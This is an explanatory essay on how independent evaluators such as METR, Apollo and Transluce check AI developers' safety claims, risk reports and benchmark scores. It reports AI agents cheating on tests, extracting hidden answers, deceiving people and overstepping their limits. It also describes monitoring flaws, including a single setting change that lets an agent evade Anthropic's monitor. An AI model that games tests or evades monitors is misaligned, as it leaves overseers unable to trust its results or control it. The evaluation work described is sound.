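OpenAI obviously preferred the higher number, but others can repeat the experiment because the games are public and the settings are available to customers. The experiment also shows how useful a developer's knowledge is, since an outsider could have read the same attempts and reasonably concluded that the model wasn't very capable.

Astra's two scores measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. An evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities should give more weight to the adapter score, since a malicious user could use those features too.

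Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this mistake in its launch coverage, when it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%.

### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) kept the model and harness the same in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and changed only the scoring. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task the model would complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

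METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. This method gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

Each of these rules has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. If the model cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, leaving those attempts out will make it look better than it is.

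METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research. So on this question, an experienced evaluator trusted evidence from the developer more than its own test result.

Evaluators can't tell from a score alone whether a model cheated. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successful runs and removed those that involved cheating. NIST reports that CAISI reviewed transcripts from a set of hacking exercises and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a task by looking up the solution online.

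### OpenAI, Epoch AI and the o3 model

An older dispute looked more like a false claim. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, published its own result for the released model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives that result as about 10%.

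Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or more computing power. It also said the difference in scores might come from the problems, since OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 and Epoch used a newer set of 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public model was different from the one it tested. BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI's head of research said at the time that the score above 25% came from aggressive computing settings.

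OpenAI had been less open about its connection to the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the company had paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems and solutions. A contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the 25.2% score was accurate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without first testing the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

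The 25.2% was probably a true result for some version of o3 with a lot of computing power. But someone who read only that figure would have expected too much of the model OpenAI released four months later.

### Working out why two results differ

An honest developer and an honest evaluator will often get different results. For example, the developer might report 20 unauthorised uses of a password in 10,000 sessions (0.2%), while the evaluator sees four in 200 runs (2%). Such a gap is weak evidence of dishonesty until the evaluator has ruled out the ordinary causes, and it makes sense to start with those that are quickest to check.

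The evaluator should first ask which version of the model each side used, and with which safeguards, since this takes only one message. If the versions differ, both results may be right. Next, it should compare settings such as the reasoning effort and the token budget. Then it can run some of its tasks in the developer's harness. It should change one thing at a time so that it knows which change made the results agree.

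If the gap remains, the developer and the evaluator may be counting different things. The developer might count only the times the model got in with a password, while the evaluator also counts failed attempts. The simplest way to check is for each to grade some of the other's transcripts.

The samples are worth examining closely only after that, because the calculation that made four cases so surprising assumed that both sides were measuring the same behaviour in the same system on similar tasks. For example, the evaluator may have left a password in plain view in every run, while only 500 of the developer's 10,000 sessions had a password for the model to find. The developer's rate in those sessions would be 20 in 500, or 4%, twice the evaluator's.

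If none of this explains the difference, the evaluator has to consider whether the developer has been candid. The evaluator could count the cases in the developer's original transcripts again. If it found 60 and the developer had reported 20, that would be serious, though carelessness could still explain it. If the developer won't say which version or settings it used, the evaluator can't determine the cause and should report both the unexplained difference and the developer's refusal.

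The evaluator should also keep a dated copy of whatever it is checking. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what changed when they revise a score.

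Random variation may well explain any single revision. But it should hurt the developer about as often as it helps, and TNW thought these changes mostly, though not entirely, favoured OpenAI. Five figures are too few to prove anything, but an evaluator working with the same developer for years could keep a record of which side each correction favoured.

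## How have outside reviewers judged developers' risk reports?

In a risk report, a developer combines test results, records and its own judgement into an argument about how dangerous a model is. METR reviewed three such reports by Anthropic between August 2025 and May 2026. Each time, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low, and METR agreed. But METR grew more critical of the reasoning, and by the last review it thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support the conclusion.

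### An answer that changed when METR asked again

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Its staff examined nine ways this could happen, such as the model hiding flaws in code for future models to exploit or copying itself out of the company's systems. They judged the risk very low but not negligible, arguing that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex ones, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

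For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the passages it had cut from the public version, a draft critique by an internal team, and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. METR also asked Anthropic to attest, in an "assurance checklist", to facts that METR wanted to rely on. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model trained that way might learn to leave such thoughts out while still acting on them, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring its reasoning.

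Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on its models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. In the published report, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged its models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. If METR had accepted the first answer, it would have relied on a false attestation that Anthropic had given in good faith.

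METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to compare those answers with what the employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published. That person's beliefs broadly matched the answers. A single interview might expose a lie that many employees know about, but it's a poor way to catch a miscommunication, because a misinformed employee would sincerely confirm the wrong answer.

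METR had to take some of Anthropic's other claims on trust. To judge how far experience with earlier models applied to Opus 4, METR needed to know how much more computing power had effectively gone into training it. Anthropic shared its estimates and some of its methods, but METR couldn't verify the figures directly. When it published the review, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many claims, and that its methods wouldn't hold up if a developer tried to game them.

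METR's main objection was to Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 couldn't conceal a dangerous motive without working out how in writing. METR thought training might have taught the model to conceal simple motives, or to recognise a test, without writing anything down, in which case Anthropic's tests would be less reassuring than they looked. METR still thought significant sabotage unlikely, because of Opus 4's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

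Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several drafts. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR's verdict therefore applies to a better report than the one Anthropic first sent. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) replied for the company that they largely agreed with METR and the internal critics. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but preferred not to delay publication. They also wrote that the exercise had supported changes to training intended to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

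### Would the tests have caught a dangerous model?

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company again supplied an unredacted report and a draft of the internal critique, and it answered more than two dozen questions. METR compared the full text with the public version and thought Anthropic had good reasons for its five redactions but could have published some of the information in one of them.

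METR agreed that Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But Anthropic also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and METR was uncertain about that. If a model can hide dangerous goals, failing to find them in tests is only weak evidence that it has none.

METR's doubt came largely from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave. It argued that generating fresh scenarios for each run largely dealt with the risk of misleading results, but METR expected the model to recognise those as artificial too. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model recognised a test and how this changed its behaviour. Without those figures, METR didn't find the results very informative.

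This affected METR's confidence in some of Anthropic's conclusions more than others. Of the eight routes to sabotage in the new report, METR fully agreed with Anthropic about five. For the other three, it only "mostly" agreed that there was little risk of the model deliberately doing poor safety research, poisoning the training data of future models or sabotaging decisions inside governments, because Anthropic's case relied on the tests of the model's goals.

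METR also had evidence from its own time-horizon tests, in which it found 19 runs where Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. Cheating on a test is very different from sabotage, but METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions seem right, because a correction like this gives evaluators evidence about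 the developer's care as well as the model's ability.

METR agreed in the end that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) added in its summary that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against sabotage inside Anthropic, which outsiders might never hear about.

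Anthropic revised its report in March, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when dangerous goals might also arise in other stages of training. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review and the next one, but METR could tell the public throughout that it was working on them, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

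### Sixteen answers about automated research

The May 2026 review dealt with a different danger, that a model might do scientific research largely by itself and so speed up the development of dangerous technology. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, and that this was enough to consider the risk low.

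Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most ordinary tests, so Anthropic couldn't use them to establish the model's limits. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

Three employees first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the results more accurately: one of the five never directly answered the question, and the other 15 participants put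 the chance below 50% after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that it had counted the person who didn't directly answer as a no because they were "clearly answering something different".

Anthropic wrote "none" when 15 people had said no and one answer was missing. The numerical difference is small, but the person whose answer was missing had given a worrying first response, and readers couldn't tell from "none" that anyone's answer was missing. METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five employees had changed their answers. It was relying on Anthropic's account of the survey and learned otherwise only from later correspondence with the company.

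METR was more troubled by the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand. Even 16 sincere answers of "Unlikely" therefore couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

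Some of the wording might also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title included ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its first line said staff's answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR added that its own randomised trials had made it doubt whether people can judge how much AI affects their work.

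Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. This could correct a mistaken yes, but if any of the other 11 had misread the question and wrongly answered no, nobody would have asked them again. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this, and METR lacked the expertise to check it for biological weapons or cyberattacks. METR was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough, because AI could still advance dramatically faster if models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

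### How METR could reject the argument and accept the conclusion

In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely on Anthropic's report alone. It would have disagreed because it had too little evidence to call the risk very low, not because it thought the risk was high. METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research of the relevant kind, and because after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any important field.

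A weak argument can have a true conclusion, and it may matter little to a reviewer who has better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer sees a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a model can automate a key field. If the survey result is 80% as likely with such a model as without one, Bayes' rule lowers the chance only to about 8%. The results of the reviewer's own tests and of months of public use might together be only 5% as likely with such a model. Adding that evidence lowers the chance to about 0.4%, and without the survey it would still be under 0.6%.

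The lack of reports is fairly strong evidence here. Many companies would have profited from announcing that a publicly sold model could run their research. A group secretly developing a weapon would have kept quiet, but a model that could do that work by itself would probably have shown similar ability in open research.

So a reader can reasonably believe that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but METR's agreement doesn't support Anthropic's method. This matters most for the next model, because if Anthropic ran the same survey on a stronger model and again got no yes answers, METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 would give no reason to trust the result. METR noted that neither Anthropic's report nor its own review applied to Claude Mythos Preview.

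The evidence that persuaded METR also arrived late. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to consider, and it never will if it keeps the model internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such internal model, which Anthropic disclosed in August. The model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic didn't plan to release it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and reported signs that its models were speeding up AI research.

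Outsiders could have reviewed that August report as well. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review but hadn't. He also complains that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

METR's labels can mislead somebody who reads only the summary tables. METR defines a "critical" issue as one severe enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion. Outside evidence had already persuaded METR of that conclusion, so the review contains no critical issues, even though METR thought Anthropic's argument failed. METR says that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if Anthropic couldn't supply it.

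METR rated the reasoning and the conclusion separately, which is more useful than a single grade and avoided two problems reasonably well. The first is that if a reviewer fills a report's gaps with its own evidence, the developer has less reason to fill them next time, so one might object that METR was too generous. The second is that a reviewer that doesn't endorse a conclusion it believes would mislead readers about the danger.

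Anthropic planned two changes in response. It would make clear that one participant had never directly answered, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements in the question. These changes correct the description of the survey without improving the survey itself. METR wrote an updated review that took the planned changes into account, and its objections to the answer options and to the gaps in the argument all remained. METR published both versions and rightly recommended the original, since someone who saw only the updated ratings would find no fault with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

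### Testing four companies' internal models

METR's Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It didn't start from a developer's argument. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined the companies' most capable internal models, combining its own tests with private information about how the companies used them.

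METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or sustained it against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face for days before the company realised.

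METR measured agents' ability with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement or stealth.

METR looked mainly at incidents in public documents, incidents the companies reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It put little weight on tests of models' inclinations or on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. This approach depends less on whether a model recognises a staged test and more on whether the companies notice incidents and pass them on. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a hard task, or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside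 artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

When METR lists its evidence, it distinguishes what it measured from what the companies told it. For example, it lists the companies' assurances that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible as "statements". A reader should treat those assurances with some care, because Anthropic's first answer to a similar question in 2025 was wrong, and a company could truthfully deny intending this even if its training had that effect by accident.

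METR had other evidence on the same point. It tested the models on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading their written reasoning could be. It also learned enough about the models' architecture to conclude that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies presumably supplied the architectural details too, but they would probably be less likely to misdescribe a model's design by accident than its training.

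METR tested Anthropic's safeguards more directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring systems while playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors couldn't see the employee's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks they would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had, so a model that has to plan in writing would find it very hard to do the same. An evaluator who had only read Anthropic's description of its monitors would have learned much less about their weaknesses.

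METR calls its Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. It said so in an update to its supporters, which is a reason to discount the claim a little. Still, METR could choose its own question and gather evidence for that report, whereas in its reviews of Anthropic it mostly commented on evidence the company had chosen.

### What a reader can check without private access

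Most people who read a developer's claims can't question its staff or test its internal models. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could verify such claims using only the information published with them, scoring 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. The six-field rubric was designed to show whether someone else could reproduce each claim. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and a lack of access to what the developer had used to run it.

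Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests. To check this, a reader needs to know what counts as harmful, what counts as a refusal, how many requests the developer tried, and with what settings. To repeat the test, the reader also needs the requests themselves. If any of this is missing, the claim may be impossible to check, even if it is true. The 21% therefore measures how checkable the claims are, not how many are accurate.

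Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, and it covered only 61 claims. If those were a random sample of all such claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Claims from the same document probably share the same faults, which makes the figure even less certain. The result also depends on a rubric he designed himself, and more claims might have passed under a more lenient one.

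A larger study reached a similar conclusion, though it used different documents and a looser test. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from model cards and benchmark reports on a three-point scale and found 38.1% of them well supported. Among claims about safety, only 26.3% were well supported, and 28.1% had no real support.

Anthropic's statement about its 16 employees shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check such a claim. The system card reported that five of them had first answered differently. But Anthropic shared the full list of questions and the details of its follow-up only with METR, so readers couldn't have known that one of the five never answered the follow-up.

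## What access lets an evaluator check a developer's account?

METR could check Anthropic's survey because it had access that ordinary readers lacked. In 2026, researchers proposed ways to describe an evaluator's level of access and terms on which developers should grant it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that an auditor can tell readers how sure it is and what it has assumed. To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer says it has never secretly trained a version of its model for cyberattacks.

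An AAL-1 audit covers one system and typically takes a few weeks. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an API, reads the model's written reasoning and can switch off the safety filters. It also interviews key staff and receives attestations about training. This access is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. But the auditor's only evidence about secret training is the developer's attestation, which it takes largely at face value at this level.

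An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor gets samples of the training and testing logs, records of how the developer allocated its computing power, and some access to the model's internal workings. The auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, interviews staff in several departments, and confirms that the model it examined is the one in public use. This can expose careless work and cherry-picked results. The auditor might also notice unexplained computing time, but only if it appears in the sampled records. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving it.

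At AAL-3, auditors stay for years. They can examine any system or decision, read internal messages about safety, and follow major training runs as they happen. If they can account for the company's computing power, they would probably discover a large secret run. But they assume their monitoring equipment works, so a company that tampered with it could fool them.

AAL-4 is for auditors who expect the company to cheat. Several independently chosen teams check its claims separately. They inspect buildings at short notice, keep logs that reveal any tampering, and take apart sample chips to look for hidden changes. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting computing power that is missing from the accounts. Governments would probably have to take part, and one possible use is to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. According to the paper's summary, auditors at this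 level can rule out significant deception, but according to its detailed description, a completely new method of evasion might still work.

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These estimates may be too low where AI models do much of the reading, since the investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days.

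A single overall level can also hide large differences between topics. For example, METR's employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring systems, about as long as an AAL-1 audit, but could attack them directly, which AAL-1 doesn't include. A reader who cares about one claim should ask what the auditor could check about it.

### What the EU and Illinois require

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must have outside evaluators test their models and must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, depending on the case, but the code doesn't specify what any of these involves.

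In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access and suggest when each might be appropriate. At AL1, the lowest, evaluators can query the model and read its outputs but get minimal information about it. The researchers equate this with best practice and think it might suit a minor update. AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about the model. They interpret "the state of the art" as this level, for models much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 gives evaluators full access to the internals, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. It might suit a case where the decision to release the model depends on the results. Regulators don't have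 to follow these interpretations.

Each kind of access removes a different reason to rely on the developer. An evaluator that can query a model can check for itself how the model answers. One that can also fine-tune the model can test the company's claim that a malicious user couldn't make it dangerous through further training. Information about the developer's own tests helps an evaluator find what those tests missed, although that information comes from the developer. With more time, an evaluator can fix a faulty test and rerun it instead of relying on the developer's results, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

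The access levels and the assurance levels measure different things. An evaluator with AL3 access could study one model in depth and still know nothing about a second model that the company used only internally. The lowest levels also differ, since AAL-1 includes the model's scores for possible next words, which AL1 leaves out.

Illinois's law, SB 315, is binding. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, as Charnock and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It also requires a yearly audit, starting in 2028 according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The audit covers only compliance with the relevant section of the law, which is narrower than testing whether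 a model is dangerous, and a company with an undemanding framework could presumably pass.

Other American laws require less. California has created an official status for qualified evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them. A bill in Congress would require large developers to be assessed by licensed evaluators every six months. For now, private agreements set most of the details of access.

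### Working inside the company

Charnock and colleagues think those agreements should provide for embedded assessments, in which evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. The central term they propose is access parity, which gives evaluators the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers who study whether models behave as intended. An evaluator with parity doesn't have to rely on the developer to choose the evidence.

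METR's work at Anthropic shows why access matters. One of the company's monitoring systems covered only activity that it had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An AI agent could change a single setting to make the system label its activity as something else, and would then probably escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An honest engineer might not have known about it, and so could have described the monitor to an outsider without mentioning it.

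Evaluators can't predict everything they will need, so Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant any further request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason. Without a stated reason, an evaluator can't tell whether a record doesn't exist, contains a trade secret or would embarrass the company. An evaluator that knows the reason may be able to address a genuine objection, for example by reading a sensitive file on a company laptop, but it still has to judge whether the reason is true.

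An evaluator with access to staff can compare written policies with what engineers say they do, and so rely less on official accounts. But employees may move sensitive conversations somewhere the evaluator can't see.

Evaluators could also test versions of the model saved during training, which would make them less dependent on the developer's account of how the model developed. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Partway through training, a model may also write things that suggest it is working against its developer, then stop writing them even though the tendency remains. An evaluator who tested only the finished model would miss this.

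A developer that decides when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results. Reviews that follow a serious incident avoid this problem, but evaluators often need the developer to tell them about the incident. Unannounced visits would show how the developer normally works, though it may need time to vet the visitors and arrange supervision. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because the developer can't choose the timing and there are no gaps between visits.

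Evaluators who keep their access can also check whether a developer's fixes work. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, separately from their Hugging Face investigation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using. They hadn't verified this when they published in October, so readers have only OpenAI's word that the fixes work.

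### Who decides what the public reads?

An evaluator with excellent access may still have to leave its best evidence out of its report. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers need to protect some information but propose three terms to limit how much readers must take on trust.

The evaluator should have editorial control, so that its published conclusions don't depend on the developer's approval. The developer may correct factual errors and redact sensitive details, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluator should say whether any redaction matters to its conclusions.

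Suppose an evaluator finds four flaws in a monitoring system, and the developer removes one from the report because attackers could exploit it. That may be reasonable, but readers will probably assume there were only three flaws unless the report says that a significant finding was left out.

In the summer exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary whether anything important is missing. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future.

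Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have no power to block publication of an assessment's findings. Some developers might want an exit clause that gives them this power. In that case, the researchers suggest that the public should still learn the assessment's purpose and dates, and readers could treat the missing findings as a bad sign. They also recommend detailed reports at least every three months, and a public response in which the developer explains which recommendations it will adopt.

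Developers also want time to repair flaws before the public hears of them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included this among seven principles for outside assessors. The rule is sensible for security flaws. If a developer doesn't repair a serious one, Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to be able to bypass the managers responsible and report it to the board, and in extreme cases to a government body.

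### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised ongoing access of the kind METR's staff had by October, and proposed limits on redaction much like those Charnock and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access as well.

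OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

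Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to statements thezvi quotes. They will investigate whether training encouraged models to work secretly against the company, whether demanding tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI won't attest to something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal, which is a useful safeguard.

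METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges that this investigation is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. They have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope.

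Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. They will see the full written reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff and any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. It considers its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

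Transluce has editorial control, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. If an internal-only model turned out to be deceptive and the released ones didn't, the public report could be accurate and still omit the most worrying result. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them.

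Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this is mostly supplementation, meaning help with the developer's own work, so an outsider should give it less weight as a check on OpenAI.

### Should the developer choose what evaluators see?

Critics say OpenAI has kept too much control. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to speak to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent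 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

thezvi welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni asked his colleagues why those conversations were happening, and says nobody had a good answer.

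OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The company also has a process for giving them statements about what they have learned informally.

The more general argument for such limits is that they protect trade secrets. Evaluators who work with several developers could carry knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally. Those who work in a developer's office may also overhear things, and employees may say more in conversation than they would in writing. Some technical access is risky too, since an evaluator can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returns.

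Other industries manage similar risks with vetting, company devices and cooling-off periods, during which an inspector can't join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that strict rules could make an evaluator less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival. That seems a good reply. Secrecy is a reasonable ground for redacting a design detail, but a weaker one for letting the company choose whom an evaluator interviews, because it may prefer to exclude the people who can best describe a failed safeguard. The evaluator could choose the interviewees instead, and OpenAI could object to particular people if it gave a reason.

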